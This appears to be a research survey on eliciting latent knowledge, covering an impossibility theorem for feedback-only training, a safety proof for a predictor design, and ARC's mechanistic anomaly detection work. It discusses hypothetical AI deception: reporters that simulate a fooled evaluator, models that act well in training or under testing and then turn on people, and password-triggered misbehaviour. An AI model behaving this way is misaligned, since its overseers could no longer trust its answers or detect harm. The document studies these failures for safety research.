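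Their experiments can't settle whether the method lets a model do better than the best evaluator it saw in training. In the addition task, the honest answer was rewarded most whenever $s$ was below 1, which was the case for about half of the training examples. The model had therefore seen many labels, between 33% and 67%, under which accuracy was rewarded most, and the 0% label called for the same behaviour. The earlier post concedes that a task like this isn't the best demonstration of why the method might work better than training on the strictest evaluators. It also reports a slight rise in sycophancy as the label approached 0%, possibly because the label was getting too far from those in training. ARC's argument would predict something like this, but a small effect on one-digit sums is weak evidence.

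The political experiment is better evidence, because none of the four training labels called for balance and the model still became more balanced when asked. But it had been much more even-handed before the researchers trained it on slanted responses. Training without the labels lowered its even-handedness by 32 percentage points, and adding them recovered 15 of those points, so the model was returning to something it had already learned from other text. "Unbiased" is also a familiar word with many examples of its use. There are no such examples for an undetectable theft, and people can't check whether the model has understood the label.

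A closer test would give all the training evaluators the same blind spot about something the model demonstrably knows, and then describe an evaluator without that blind spot. If the model still answered as the best real evaluator would, it would be doing what ARC feared in 2022.

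## An impossibility theorem for training on feedback alone

So far, the case against training a reporter on labelled clips has rested on informal stories about thieves and Bayes nets. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (June 2026), by Friedl, Ward and colleagues, formalises the central part of that case. The main theorem covers training strategies that could, as far as the developers know, return any model that earns the highest possible reward in training. No such strategy is certain to produce an honest model, even if all the training feedback is correct.

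### The weather reporter

Friedl and colleagues describe the problem with a *causal influence diagram*. This is a Bayes net whose arrows run from causes to effects, with two extra kinds of node. A decision node stands for an agent's choice, and the arrows into it show what the agent can see when it chooses. A utility node stands for the reward.

Their example is an AI that reads weather reports and answers questions about the weather. Its diagram has these nodes:

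- $M_1$, $M_2$ and $M_3$ are the measured temperature, rainfall and wind speed, which the AI sees.
- $Y$ is whether the sun was shining. It affects the measurements, but no instrument records it.
- $Q$ is the question, which names one variable and asks for its value.
- $D$ is the AI's answer, the only decision in the diagram.
- $U$ is the reward, which depends on the question, the answer and the measurements.

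A variable is *observable* at a decision if an arrow runs from it into that decision, and *latent* otherwise. Sunshine is latent for the AI. It is also latent for the developers, who see the same reports, so the diagram has no arrow from $Y$ to $U$. They can reward a correct answer about the temperature but cannot check an answer about sunshine. The AI may still be able to infer sunshine from the measurements.

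ELK concerns variables that are latent for the people asking the questions. Better instruments can make a latent variable observable, as when Johann Galle saw Neptune through a telescope in 1846, after astronomers had inferred its existence from irregularities in the orbit of Uranus. But developers are unlikely ever to observe every fact they care about, and access to the data isn't always enough. A drone's operator may receive the same laser-scanner feed as the drone but be unable to make out any objects in it.

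The diagram also represents changes in conditions. For example, reports from a hotter country might have an average temperature of 20°C instead of 10°C. Each set of conditions is a probability distribution $\sigma$, and the developers can train on only some of these distributions, which form the set $S$.

### Truthful and honest answers

In this framework, an agent is a rule that gives a policy (a way of choosing answers) for every distribution. It is *robustly capable* if each policy earns the highest expected reward possible for that distribution. Suppose the wind gauge jams and always shows "no wind", while the developers check answers against a different station. Once a robustly capable reporter learns of the fault, it stops repeating the gauge's reading and estimates the wind from the other measurements.

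A *training strategy* consists of a reward that depends only on variables the developers can observe, a procedure for collecting data, and an algorithm that turns an initial agent and the data into a trained agent. To solve ELK, the strategy must produce a robustly capable agent that answers honestly, including about variables the developers cannot observe.

An answer is *truthful* if it is correct, so that $D = Y$. It is *honest* if it is the agent's own best guess. Write $\mathcal{M}^*$ for the way the world actually works, $\mathcal{M}^A$ for the agent's model of it, and $\mathbf{pa}^D$ for everything the agent sees when it answers. The answer $D = y$ is honest if no other value is more probable in the agent's model:

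$$y \in \arg\max_{v} \Pr_{\mathcal{M}^A}(Y = v \mid \mathbf{pa}^D),$$

where $\arg\max$ picks out the value, or values, with the highest probability.

An agent that gives sunshine a probability of 60%, and rain and fog 20% each, is honest only if it answers "sunshine".

An honest answer can be false because the available evidence is wrong or because the person answering has a bad model of the world. A football referee whose linesmen are right 99% of the time will sometimes repeat their mistakes, and nobody in his position could do better. Another referee, whose linesmen are perfect, honestly overrules a correct call because he wrongly believes that someone has bribed them.

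ARC had not formally defined "knows". This definition does, but it gives no method for finding $\mathcal{M}^A$ inside a neural network. It is also stricter than ARC's standard, which counts a wrong answer as a failure only if the model unambiguously knows better. Under this definition, an agent is dishonest if it reports one value when it considers another even slightly more likely.

### When rewarding the truth is enough

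Developers can't reward honesty directly, because they can't see what the agent believes. They might instead reward true answers and hope the agent answers honestly. Theorem 4.1 gives conditions under which true answers and honest answers coincide.

The agent must be in a position to know the answer, meaning that whatever it sees, the actual world leaves only one possible value $y^*$:

$$\Pr_{\mathcal{M}^*}(Y = y^* \mid \mathbf{pa}^D) = 1.$$

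It must also be capable enough. Let $\delta$ be its regret, the most expected reward it gives up under any distribution compared with the best policy. The theorem states that there is a threshold $\delta^*$ such that

$$\delta < \delta^* \;\Rightarrow\; \arg\max_y \Pr_{\mathcal{M}^A}(Y = y \mid \mathbf{pa}^D) = y^*.$$

Below the threshold the agent's best guess is always right, so its honest policies are exactly its truthful ones.

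The proof builds on *Robust agents learn causal world models* (2024), by Richens and Everitt, who also co-authored the new theorem. They showed that an agent that does well under enough changes of conditions must have learned how its environment works, and that the errors in its probabilities shrink in proportion to its regret $\delta$. The agent therefore gives the true value a probability of at least $1 - C\delta$ for some constant $C$. If $C\delta$ is below one half, the agent gives the true value a higher probability than any other. If $C$ were 10, a regret below 0.05 would be enough.

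This holds for almost all environments that meet two conditions. First, no single policy can be best under every distribution, because then the agent could succeed without learning anything about the world. Second, the agent's answer can't affect the facts that determine its reward, which excludes a forecaster whose forecasts move the market.

Rewarding true answers favours honesty even in an agent that can't always know the truth, because giving its best guess gives it the best chance of a reward. If an infallible video review checked every call, the referee with fallible linesmen would do best by reporting what he believed. Economists use similar methods to get honest forecasts from people, but they have to keep paying the forecasters. A solution to ELK has to work without an infallible review, and it has to produce a model that stays honest after training, when no reward depends on its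 answers.

### Mistakes that the model can predict

Friedl and colleagues therefore add a node $E$ for the evaluator's verdict. The reward is 1 if $D = E$ and 0 otherwise. An agent that always gives the answer it expects from the evaluator is an *evaluation simulator*. The human simulator is the special case in which the evaluator is a person, but the evaluator could also be a person with AI assistants or the judge of a debate.

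Both remaining theorems compare two guesses that a well-informed agent could make from what it sees under conditions $\sigma$:

$$\hat{Y}_\sigma = \arg\max_y \Pr_\sigma(Y = y \mid \mathbf{pa}^D), \qquad \hat{E}_\sigma = \arg\max_y \Pr_\sigma(E = y \mid \mathbf{pa}^D).$$

$\hat{Y}_\sigma$ is the agent's best guess about the truth, and $\hat{E}_\sigma$ is its best guess about the verdict. By Theorem 5.1, if $\hat{E}_\sigma \neq \hat{Y}_\sigma$ for some question and some $\sigma$ in $S$, then every agent that is robustly capable in training answers $\hat{E}_\sigma$. The agent gives this answer even though its best guess about the truth is different, because the evaluator's answer earns more reward.

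Suppose a model labels computer code as correct or faulty, and an engineer judges its labels. She overlooks one kind of bug 70% of the time. On code with that bug, "faulty" earns a reward in 30% of cases and "correct" in 70%, so training favours "correct". If she overlooked the bug only 30% of the time, and nothing in the code indicated when she would, "faulty" would earn more. This refines the earlier point that one labelling mistake can earn the human simulator more reward, since that happens only if the simulator can predict the mistake.

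### Perfect feedback

Now suppose that the engineer labels only code she can judge without error. Later, people use the model on code that somebody has written to hide subtle failures from her. Theorem 5.2 covers this case. If $\hat{E}_\sigma = \hat{Y}_\sigma$ for every $\sigma$ in $S$, but $\hat{E}_{\tilde\sigma} \neq \hat{Y}_{\tilde\sigma}$ for some $\tilde\sigma$ outside $S$, then a strategy that is indifferent between robustly capable agents may output the evaluation simulator. The argument has four steps:

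1. Consider two goals that a model might acquire. One is to say whether the code is correct, and the other is to say what the engineer would conclude.
2. On the training code her verdict is always right, so exactly the same policies are best for both goals.
3. On the code with hidden failures the goals conflict. "Faulty" achieves the first and fails the second, while "correct" does the reverse.
4. Take an agent that pursues the second goal under all conditions and has an accurate model of the world. It earns the highest possible reward in training, so an indifferent strategy may return it.

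This agent understands the hidden failure. Researchers call this *goal misgeneralization* because the agent's skill carries over to new conditions but the intended goal does not. Friedl and colleagues assume that the engineer reasons flawlessly from an accurate model of the world, which they call overly optimistic. She still errs when the evidence she sees is misleading, so the argument doesn't depend on the evaluator reasoning badly.

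### How much the theorem rules out

A strategy is indifferent between two agents if, for all the developers know, it could output either one. If we assume that a strategy is indifferent among all the agents that do as well as possible in training, the proof only has to show that one of those agents is a simulator.

The paper's abstract describes the result as covering every feedback-based strategy that depends only on the agent's behaviour. That is right only if "depends only on the agent's behaviour" rules out any bias built into the training algorithm. Gradient descent may use only feedback on answers and still tend to find one kind of network among many that answer equally well. Indifference is relative to what the developers know, so the theorem would no longer apply if they discovered that ordinary training reliably finds honest reporters, even if the training stayed the same. *Evaluation-Conditioned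 Training* depends on a similar hope about how models generalize.

The theorem also gives no probabilities, so a developer can't use it to estimate how likely a strategy is to produce a simulator. Even a strategy that did so only once in a million runs would fail to guarantee honesty. This matches ARC's worst-case standard.

The theorem also doesn't cover methods that look inside the model. The framework defines an agent by the policies it produces, so two networks that always behave alike count as the same agent even if their internals differ. A penalty on a reporter's internal computation, or a probe that reads the network's activations, can give developers a reason to expect one agent over another, in which case the strategy is no longer indifferent. Friedl and colleagues suggest using such methods to provide feedback.

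Breaking the tie can still favour the wrong strategy. In ARC's counterexamples, penalties on complexity and computation time favour the human simulator. The informal argument covers this case, but the theorem doesn't, because it applies only when there is no known preference between the strategies.

The theorem also assumes that the model and the developers describe the world with the same variables, so there is no ontology mismatch. This makes the result stronger in one respect, because it shows that shared concepts alone would not solve the problem. Christiano and colleagues introduced the two reporters with a predictor and a labeller that had different Bayes nets, but the reporters still tie even if the model has a node that means exactly "the diamond is in the vault".

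But with shared variables, an honest reporter only has to look up that node, while a simulator has to predict what the evaluator would think. ARC expected the simulator to be simpler because translating between different concepts can take a great deal of description. Without that difficulty, a preference for simplicity would probably favour honesty. The theorem's main premise, indifference, is therefore easier to doubt in the setting where Friedl and colleagues prove the theorem.

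The theorem mostly makes ARC's argument more general. ARC answered each improvement in the labels with a new reporter that imitated the improved labeller. Theorem 5.2 covers all such improvements at once, because any evaluator that still errs somewhere outside training has a simulator that fits the training data perfectly. Better evaluators can make those errors rarer, which matters a great deal in practice, but as long as any errors remain, the simulator fits the training data as well as an honest reporter does.

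### A safety proof with a different premise

Friedl and colleagues note that their results also apply to systems that predict without pursuing goals, such as Scientist AI, a design Yoshua Bengio and others proposed in 2025. In July 2026, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues proved a safety guarantee for such a system in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*. Ward is an author of both papers. The two results are compatible because the second doesn't assume indifference.

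The design's training data presents direct measurements, program outputs and proven theorems as facts. It presents almost everything else as a claim somebody made, such as "the guard wrote that the diamond is safe". To explain such a record, the system has to treat the truth of the claim as a latent variable and give it a probability. People can then ask whether the diamond is safe, and not just what the guard would write. Robert Wiblin, summarizing an interview with Bengio, presents this as Bengio's way of addressing ELK.

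Training aims at the Bayesian posterior $P_n$, the probabilities that follow from a prior and a fixed dataset. The loss $J$ of a predictor $Q$ has to satisfy

$$J(Q) \ge 0, \qquad J(Q) = 0 \iff Q = P_n.$$

Unlike an indifferent strategy, which has many equally good results, this loss has a single best result, even for questions about latent facts that no person could label. If the evidence as a whole points to a theft, a predictor that repeats a fooled guard's verdict has a higher loss than one that reports the posterior. This holds even if the developers never observe the theft, because the posterior depends only on the prior and the data.

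They do need a loss with this property, and Bengio and colleagues state it as a requirement without supplying an algorithm. Calculating the exact posterior is generally infeasible. The variable named "the diamond is safe" might also come to mean "a careful person would conclude that the diamond is safe", which could explain much of what people write equally well. Bengio and colleagues expect the variable to take the intended meaning because one fact can explain measurements, paraphrases and claims from many sources more compactly. They present this as an assumption that developers should test. It resembles the hope behind ARC's complexity penalty and is vulnerable to the same objection if human concepts are hard to specify in the predictor's terms.

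The guarantee itself concerns harm. A predictor counts as dangerous if it would raise the risk of a specified harm above a set limit, even behind a filter that withholds answers the predictor itself considers risky. Bengio and colleagues sort predictors into bands with similar loss. Let $R$ be the largest share of dangerous predictors in any band before training, and let $C$ be the largest factor by which training increases that share within a band. Then, at every step of training,

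$$\Pr(\text{the predictor is dangerous}) \le C \times R.$$

If $R$ were one in a trillion and $C$ were 1,000, the probability would be at most one in a billion. The proof adds up the bands, so the guarantee depends on the argument that $C$ and $R$ are small, and nobody can compute either in practice. Bengio and colleagues expect $C$ to be small because training never rewards a predictor for the effects of its answers on the world. LawZero, Bengio's research organization, describes the result as a formal case that rests on assumptions, not an absolute guarantee.

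They expect $R$ to be small because serious harm would take many coordinated errors. In their illustration, a chatbot harms 100 users over 100 critical turns each, and 1% of predictors make any given error. If the errors were independent, the share of predictors making all 10,000 would be $10^{-20{,}000}$. The theorem doesn't assume independence, which would be a bad assumption for a human simulator because its errors all come from the single rule of answering as a person would. Predictors that make thousands of these errors together could therefore be far more common than that.

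Bengio and colleagues say that their design only partially mitigates the ELK problem. A predictor might compute something in its hidden layers that is missing from its answers and still satisfy their definition of caution, which only rules out confidence that the posterior doesn't support. They argue that safety doesn't require a full solution, because hidden knowledge becomes dangerous only when it leads the predictor to underestimate harm across many related questions.

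## Attempt 4: ARC's turn to heuristic arguments

The earlier attempts all try to train a reporter that answers questions honestly. During 2022, ARC largely stopped working on this directly and concentrated almost entirely on its favourite idea from the 2021 report, looking for the reasons behind a model's consistency. Christiano described the plan that November in *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*. People would work out why the predictor normally forecasts a diamond on screen, then check whether each new forecast has the same cause, instead of asking the predictor whether the diamond is safe. This means looking inside the model, so the impossibility theorem for training on feedback alone doesn't apply.

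### The normal reason for a diamond on screen

On the SmartVault, the plan has four steps:

1. Collect clips in which the diamond appears to stay in the vault because it really does stay there.
2. Find an explanation, called $\pi$, of why this particular predictor forecasts a diamond on these clips.
3. When the predictor forecasts a diamond for a new plan, test whether $\pi$ accounts for that forecast too.
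4. If it doesn't, reject the plan.

The pattern to explain is very specific. Millions of pixels form a picture of a diamond, several cameras show the diamond from consistent angles, and the picture hardly changes from one frame to the next. One explanation is that training made the predictor match reality, and diamonds really look like this. Christiano wants a different kind of explanation, which refers only to the network's weights and inputs. A very simple predictor might contain an object called "diamond" whose properties stay the same by assumption. For a predictor that simulates physics, the explanation would be longer and would involve cameras picking up light reflected from atoms that keep a stable arrangement.

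Now suppose a robber swaps the diamond for a fake between two frames. The footage looks the same because the robber studied the diamond and built something that reflects light in the same way. The atoms on the pedestal didn't keep a stable arrangement, so $\pi$ doesn't cover this clip. It wouldn't cover the clip even if the fake were correct down to the last atom. Atoms normally stay in place because they return to their positions after small disturbances, whereas the swap was an enormous disturbance designed to leave no trace. Christiano suspects that nobody can steal the diamond while it keeps appearing on camera for the normal reason. If somebody managed it, he thinks it would be plausible to say that they hadn't stolen the diamond.

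He called this approach *mechanistic anomaly detection*. Ordinary anomaly detection looks for unusual inputs, but this method looks for inputs that the model handles in an unusual way, even if they look ordinary. It might also expose a model that deceives its developers. Suppose a model predicts videos accurately during training only in order to survive, then starts giving false answers once people rely on it. The same parts of the network may be active in both periods, but its answers would depend on its beliefs during training and on its strategy afterward.

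The plan is attractive for ELK because it doesn't require training a reporter, which could turn into a human simulator. But it depends on a notion of "explanation" that ARC didn't yet have.

### Estimates that a later argument can correct

ARC looked for something weaker than a proof, because nobody expects to prove that a detailed simulation of physics will keep a diamond in place. A *heuristic argument* uses a computation's structure to estimate how the computation behaves, and further arguments can revise the estimate. It often starts by assuming that two quantities are unrelated until somebody finds a connection. *Formalizing the presumption of independence* (2022), by Christiano, Eric Neyman and Mark Xu, posed the problem of turning this reasoning into precise rules. At the time, ARC called the problem central to its approach to ELK. Filan (2023), introducing an interview with Xu, explained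 that a formal theory of heuristic arguments might make it possible to define a mechanistic anomaly mathematically.

An invented example shows how such an estimate works. Suppose the vault has a camera and a pressure plate under the diamond. Let $X$ be 1 if the camera shows a diamond and 0 if it doesn't, and let $Y$ be 1 if the plate registers the diamond's weight and 0 if it doesn't. Each is 1 in 90% of clips. The product $XY$ is 1 only when both readings are normal, so its mean is the share of clips in which that happens. If the readings are unrelated, the estimate is

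$$E[XY] \approx E[X]\,E[Y] = 0.9 \times 0.9 = 0.81.$$

Somebody then points out that both readings depend on whether the diamond is there. The exact formula has a second term, the covariance, which measures how much two quantities vary together:

$$E[XY] = E[X]\,E[Y] + \mathrm{Cov}(X,Y).$$

If both sensors work perfectly, $X$ and $Y$ always equal a third quantity $Z$, which is 1 when the diamond is there. Their covariance is then the variance of $Z$, which is $0.9 \times 0.1 = 0.09$, and the corrected estimate is $0.81 + 0.09 = 0.90$. This is exactly right because the two readings always match.

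The correction makes the estimate more accurate and attributes the extra 0.09 to the diamond. If the readings on a new clip agree for some other reason, the correction doesn't account for their agreement.

In a neural network there are far too many quantities to treat one pair at a time by hand. One of ARC's methods, *cumulant propagation*, starts from the means and covariances of the inputs and calculates approximately what each layer of the network does to them. For more accuracy, it also tracks how three or more quantities vary together. (Means, covariances and these higher-order measures are all called cumulants.)

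### Good reasons and unusual ones

A realistic explanation will combine many reasons, some of which may be bad. Even if the training clips contain no tampering, the predictor may have assigned tampering a small probability, and a full explanation of its forecasts would include that possibility. People might not be able to tell which parts of the explanation describe tampering.

Christiano's answer is a pessimistic test. It uses a small number $\varepsilon$ that is larger than the share of diamond sightings in training that bad reasons could account for. Any set of reasons that accounts for at least $1-\varepsilon$ of the training sightings might then be the complete set of good reasons, so the test treats a new sighting as suspicious if even one such set fails to account for it.

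Suppose the explanation contains these three reasons, with invented shares:

| Why the diamond appears on camera | Share of sightings in training |
|---|---|
| Nobody tries to steal it | 90% |
| A defence stops the thief | 9.95% |
| Somebody has tampered with the sensors | 0.05% |

With $\varepsilon$ = 0.1%, a set has to account for 99.9% of sightings. A set that leaves out only tampering still accounts for 99.95%, so the test flags a clip that only tampering can explain. A set that leaves out only the defence accounts for 90.05%, which is too little, so the test accepts a clip in which a defence worked.

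The test can flag innocent clips. If a billion equally common mechanisms keep images stable and $\varepsilon$ is one in a billion, the test can leave out any one of them and flag a clip that depends on it. Christiano considered such mistakes mild. People could choose a smaller $\varepsilon$, or have the AI pick plans that succeed for roughly the usual mixture of reasons. The method also needs strict rules about how to divide an explanation, because if the test could split it into arbitrarily narrow pieces, it could always leave out exactly the piece that covers the new clip.

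A clever defence against a new kind of theft is a much harder case. If the training clips contain no robberies, a successful defence is just as unfamiliar as tampering, and the test will flag both. Commenting on paulfchristiano's forum copy of the post (2022), Vaniver objected that wanting to do things for unusual reasons is the typical important case. This seems right, at least for the vault, because the owner wants a powerful AI that can stop thefts in ways nobody has thought of, and a detector that rejects every new defence would lose much of that benefit.

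Christiano had seen the problem and proposed using both sensors. The diamond is safe whether nobody tries to steal it or a defence stops the thief, and a safe diamond makes both sensors read normal. Tampering produces the same two readings without a safe diamond. The test should therefore look for a set of reasons that explains each reading separately on the new clip but explains as little as possible of why the two agree.

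If a robber has tampered with both sensors, the set can include the tampering's effect on each reading but leave out its contribution to their agreement, because that contribution was negligible in training. The agreement is then unexplained, and the test flags the clip. If an unfamiliar defence has kept the diamond safe, the set must include the defence's effect on the diamond to account for either reading. It must also include the diamond's effect on the agreement between the readings, because that effect accounted for nearly all the agreement in training. The agreement is then explained, and the clip passes.

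This is a neat answer, but it works only if explanations can be taken apart this way. ARC mostly set it aside until it knew more about what explanations would look like.

Christiano also suggested trying the idea on small problems. One uses a 100 by 100 grid in the Game of Life, with sensors at positions (25, 25) and (75, 75) that report whether a cell is alive. A glider takes 200 steps to travel from one to the other. In the training examples, whenever the second sensor shows a live cell exactly 200 steps after the first, it is because a single glider passed both. The detector has to recognize a case in which two separate gliders happen to arrive at the right times. Christiano expected ordinary training to be enough to solve this as a case of ELK, because a human simulator would be no easier to learn than a direct translator. Solving it by finding the normal explanation seemed much harder,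 and he thought a method that could do so would probably extend to more difficult cases.

### Counting surprises

ARC developed *surprise accounting* to judge whether an explanation is complete. It measures surprise in bits, where one bit is the surprise of correctly calling a fair coin toss. The total is the surprise of everything that has to be checked in the explanation, plus whatever is still surprising about the model's performance once the explanation is known. Training can also be measured in bits, roughly as the amount of selection it took to find this network among all possible ones. ARC counts an explanation as a full understanding if its total surprise is no larger than that amount.

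The Alignment Research Center's *AlgZoo* applies this to very small networks that find the position of the second-largest number in a list. The smallest has 10 parameters and receives only two numbers, so it has to find the position of the smaller one. It makes a mistake about once in 13,000 tries.

For this network, the difference between the two output scores has the form $a_0x_0 - a_1x_1$, where $x_0$ and $x_1$ are the inputs. The coefficients $a_0$ and $a_1$ take different values in six regions of the plane. In four of these regions, it is enough to know which coefficient is larger to show that the network always answers correctly. In the other two, the coefficients have to be almost equal, and any small difference between them produces errors. ARC's researchers counted the checks as follows:

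| What they checked | Surprise |
|---|---|
| The signs of all 10 parameters, and whether 4 of them are above or below 1 in size | 14 bits |
| Which coefficient is larger in each of four regions | 4 bits |
| That the coefficients agree to about 1 part in $2^{11}$ in each of two regions | 22 bits |
| Total | 40 bits |

From these checks they calculated an error rate of about 1 in $2\pi \times 2^{11}$, or 1 in 13,000, which is so close to the measured rate that almost no surprise is left unexplained. They find it plausible that training performed 40 bits of selection, so they are fairly comfortable calling this a full understanding.

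The method soon becomes impractical because the number of regions grows exponentially with the depth of the network. Using approximate symmetries, ARC more or less understood a network with 32 parameters that finds the second-largest of three numbers with 98.5% accuracy. The next network it studied closely has 432 parameters and does the same task for ten numbers with 95.3% accuracy. ARC worked out what five of its 16 hidden neurons approximately compute, but couldn't turn that into a good estimate of the network's accuracy. The 32-parameter network was therefore the largest trained network in this family that ARC could more or less explain, and people did much of that work. The plan requires an algorithm that can explain networks with billions of parameters.

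### Outputs too rare to observe

Explanations might also help estimate how often a model does something very rare. If a model misbehaves on one input in a billion, a million random tests have only about a 0.1% chance of revealing it. Once many people use the model, such an input may turn up, and new conditions may make it more common.

Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, studied this with small transformers, the type of network behind modern language models. Given a precisely specified distribution of inputs, the task was to estimate the probability that the model would produce a particular token, even when random sampling would never find it. They compared two approaches:

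- *Importance sampling* searches for inputs that produce the rare output, then corrects the estimate for having looked for them.
- *Activation extrapolation* fits a probability distribution to values inside the network and uses its tail to estimate the chance of the rare output, without needing an example.

Both methods did better than plain random sampling, but importance sampling did best. That was disappointing for ARC, since activation extrapolation is much closer to a heuristic argument. The result doesn't settle which approach is better, because importance sampling only helps if its search can find the right inputs. A model might misbehave only when it receives a secret password, stored in a form that nobody can reverse. Searching wouldn't find the password, but an estimate based on the network's structure might still show that some input triggers the behaviour.

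*Competing with sampling* (Alignment Research Center, 2025) gives a simple example of how much knowing a network's structure can help. Suppose a catastrophe happens only if three independent conditions all hold, each with a probability of one in a million. The probability of a catastrophe is then $10^{-18}$. Measuring it directly would take about $10^{18}$ samples, but someone who knows about the three conditions can estimate the probability of each separately, with about three million samples in total. It is much less clear how to find such conditions inside a trained network, or how to show that they are independent.

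### Matolcsi's objections

David Matolcsi worked at ARC from October 2023 to January 2025 and left because he had become very sceptical of its plan. He then wrote a series of posts on the obstacles it faced, and ARC drew attention to them on its blog.

The obstacle that worried him most is that some behaviour has no explanation inside a network. A language model follows "Barack" with "Obama" because a man of that name became president. Within the network, this is just a fact about the training data, which ARC calls an empirical regularity. An explanation of the network's behaviour has to take such facts as given. But if it can take anything as given, it could also treat "the model behaves well when asked to" as a fact about the data, and it would then be useless for detecting deception.

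Explaining too much is also a danger. A model may represent the facts that apples fall and that the moon orbits the earth without representing gravity as the cause of both. A search that prefers deep explanations could use all its compute rediscovering Newton's theory and never reach the part of the network that produces a deceptive plan.

In 2026, ARC had a clearer answer than when Matolcsi left. In *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, ARC researcher Michael Winer explains that researchers may learn about a network's inputs from examples, but have to explain everything the network does with them. For instance, they have to count how often people ask for help with homework, because reasoning about the network can't reveal it. Winer considers this safe because, unless somebody has tampered with the data, nature hasn't adapted to fool anybody, whereas training has shaped the network to look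 good to people. This makes the distinction Matolcsi asked for, but it also makes the goal more ambitious, and Winer says that ARC has spent very little time on this part of the problem.

Matolcsi sets out his other objections, mostly about anomaly detection, in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection* (2025). ARC often worked on an easier version of the problem, in which people have a trustworthy model that is too slow for everyday use and a fast model they don't trust. An anomaly is any answer the slow model wouldn't have given. As Matolcsi understood it, the rough idea was to find parts of the two models that play the same role. He doubts that the two models necessarily have such parts. For example, the slow model could be a chess program that examines every possible continuation, and the fast one a network that recognizes good moves without searching. They often choose the same move, but he can't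 imagine matching the network's activations to steps in an exhaustive search.

Matolcsi also expects many false alarms. In his example, a robber sends a swarm of nanobots to take the diamond, and the AI builds its own swarm and shoots them down before they leave the vault. The diamond is safe, but not for the usual reason. ARC's researchers agreed that something this outlandish could set off a detector trained on ordinary clips, while Matolcsi suspected that a slightly unfamiliar drill would be enough. He adds that it may not be meaningful to call this a disagreement, because nobody had an algorithm whose behaviour they could discuss.

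To distinguish tampering from new but honest defences, ARC had a further idea. If you remove half the actions from an honest plan, the robber may get the diamond, but the cameras will still agree with one another. If you remove half the actions from a plan to tamper with the cameras, one camera may show a diamond while another shows an empty pedestal. Matolcsi thinks this is clever and might be useful in some cases, but he raises four problems:

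- It has little to do with heuristic arguments. People could delete or disturb parts of a plan at random and look for contradictions, without any theory of explanation.
- The number of ways to remove actions grows exponentially. He isn't very worried about this, because an efficient search could probably find the revealing ones.
- The AI could hire people to tamper with the cameras, or build another AI to do it. Half of that plan may simply fail, without leaving the cameras in conflict.
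- An honest AI may have to defend the cameras against a robber who is trying to tamper with them. Removing half its actions would leave some cameras undefended, so the test would flag an honest plan.

ARC acknowledged the last of these as a weakness and had no solution. For the hired helpers, ARC hoped to remove parts of the explanation instead of parts of the plan. An explanation of the footage might include "they will tamper with the first camera" and "they will tamper with the second camera", and removing one would expose the contradiction. But the explanation of an honest defence might include "gravity is constant", and Matolcsi has no idea what the cameras should show without it.

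His last objection concerns models that behave well in training and turn on people later. Christiano had hoped that this change would count as a new reason for the model's answers. Matolcsi points out that the reason could equally be the old one, since the model has always done whatever would gain it the most power in the long run. Both descriptions seem accurate, and which one a detector would use depends on how finely it distinguishes between reasons. Nobody can settle this without a definition of an explanation.

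### Competing with random sampling

In 2025, ARC gave itself a more concrete target. Anyone can estimate a network's average output by running it on random inputs, and with $1/\varepsilon^2$ inputs the expected squared error is $\varepsilon^2$ times the variance of the output. ARC's *matching sampling principle* is a conjecture that an estimate based on the network's structure can always do at least as well with about the same amount of computation. In its simplest form, it states that every network $M$ has a short explanation $\pi$ that lets an estimator $G$ achieve

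$$\big(G(M,\pi,\varepsilon) - E[M(x)]\big)^2 \le \varepsilon^2\,\mathrm{Var}[M(x)].$$

The estimator also has to be "mechanistic", a word ARC has not formally defined. Neyman and colleagues at the Alignment Research Center illustrate it with a network that takes $n$ bits as input. A rough argument suggests that its average output is 0, but it outputs 1 on each of a hundred inputs that somebody tries. Someone who relies on samples would conclude that the average is about 1. A mechanistic estimator must instead give $100/2^n$, because there is no structural reason to expect an output of 1 on the other inputs. This restriction makes sense for a model that behaves well whenever it suspects a test, because its good behaviour on a hundred tests is no evidence of how it behaves when it doesn't suspect one.

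As stated, the principle has a loophole, because $\pi$ could contain the answer. ARC closes it by requiring one explanation to work for questions chosen at random after the explanation is fixed. A more practical version also requires that finding the explanation takes no more than a constant multiple of the computation used to train the network. If the multiple were one, training and explaining a network would take twice as much computation as training it alone, which Neyman considers a small sacrifice for avoiding catastrophe.

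ARC wants to build the explanation while the network trains, because a finished network might be as hard to understand as the scrambled human simulators that defeated some entries in the 2022 contest. Winer argues that an observer wouldn't have to unscramble anything if they recorded each new piece of structure as training added it.

ARC's strongest published result is for untrained networks. In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) studied multilayer perceptrons with random weights. These are simple networks in which every neuron in a layer connects to every neuron in the next. They estimated the average output by cumulant propagation, without running any inputs through the network. For a network of width $n$ and fixed depth, they proved that random sampling takes time proportional to $n^2/\varepsilon^2$ to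 reach a squared error of about $\varepsilon^2$, while their best method takes time proportional to $n/\varepsilon^2$, provided the error is small enough. The proof covers polynomial activation functions (the step each neuron applies to its input), but the experiments used the more common ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero.

With 256 neurons per layer, the method's advantage depended heavily on depth:

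| Hidden layers | Best methods compared with random sampling |
|---|---|
| 2 | About 1,000 times better |
| 4 | About 10 to 100 times better |
| 8 | Worse at the most detailed setting |

The method also estimated rare events well. In networks with four hidden layers, it used about as much computation as 5,695 random samples. Its typical error was below 30% even for events 100 times too rare for that many samples to detect reliably. It beat every alternative until the events were nearly 10,000 times too rare. This clearly improves on the 2024 results, although the networks are simpler.

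One of these networks, with four hidden layers of 256 neurons, has about 330,000 weights, compared with 432 in the trained network that ARC couldn't explain. But its weights are random, so they contain no knowledge, and ELK is about what a network has learned. Wu and colleagues also used their estimates to train a network with 8 neurons per layer to imitate a random one with 16. This worked, but was slightly less efficient than ordinary training, possibly because the estimates are only reliable for random weights.

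In *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge*, ARC concedes that its methods break down as networks get deeper and invites outsiders to improve on them, starting with networks of eight hidden layers. The contest moved on to 32 layers on 18 June 2026, with more than $150,000 in total prizes, according to AIcrowd's *Phase 1 of the White-Box Estimation Challenge is LIVE* (2026). ARC encourages contestants to use language models, partly to find out how much of its research the models can now do.

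### ARC's goal in 2026

Christiano, who had left ARC by April 2024, announced in *Returning to ARC* (2026) that he was back as executive director, with Jacob Hilton remaining as vice president of research. He describes a plan to find mechanistic explanations of how a network behaves in training, use them to predict how it will behave elsewhere, and train the network to reduce any predicted bad behaviour.

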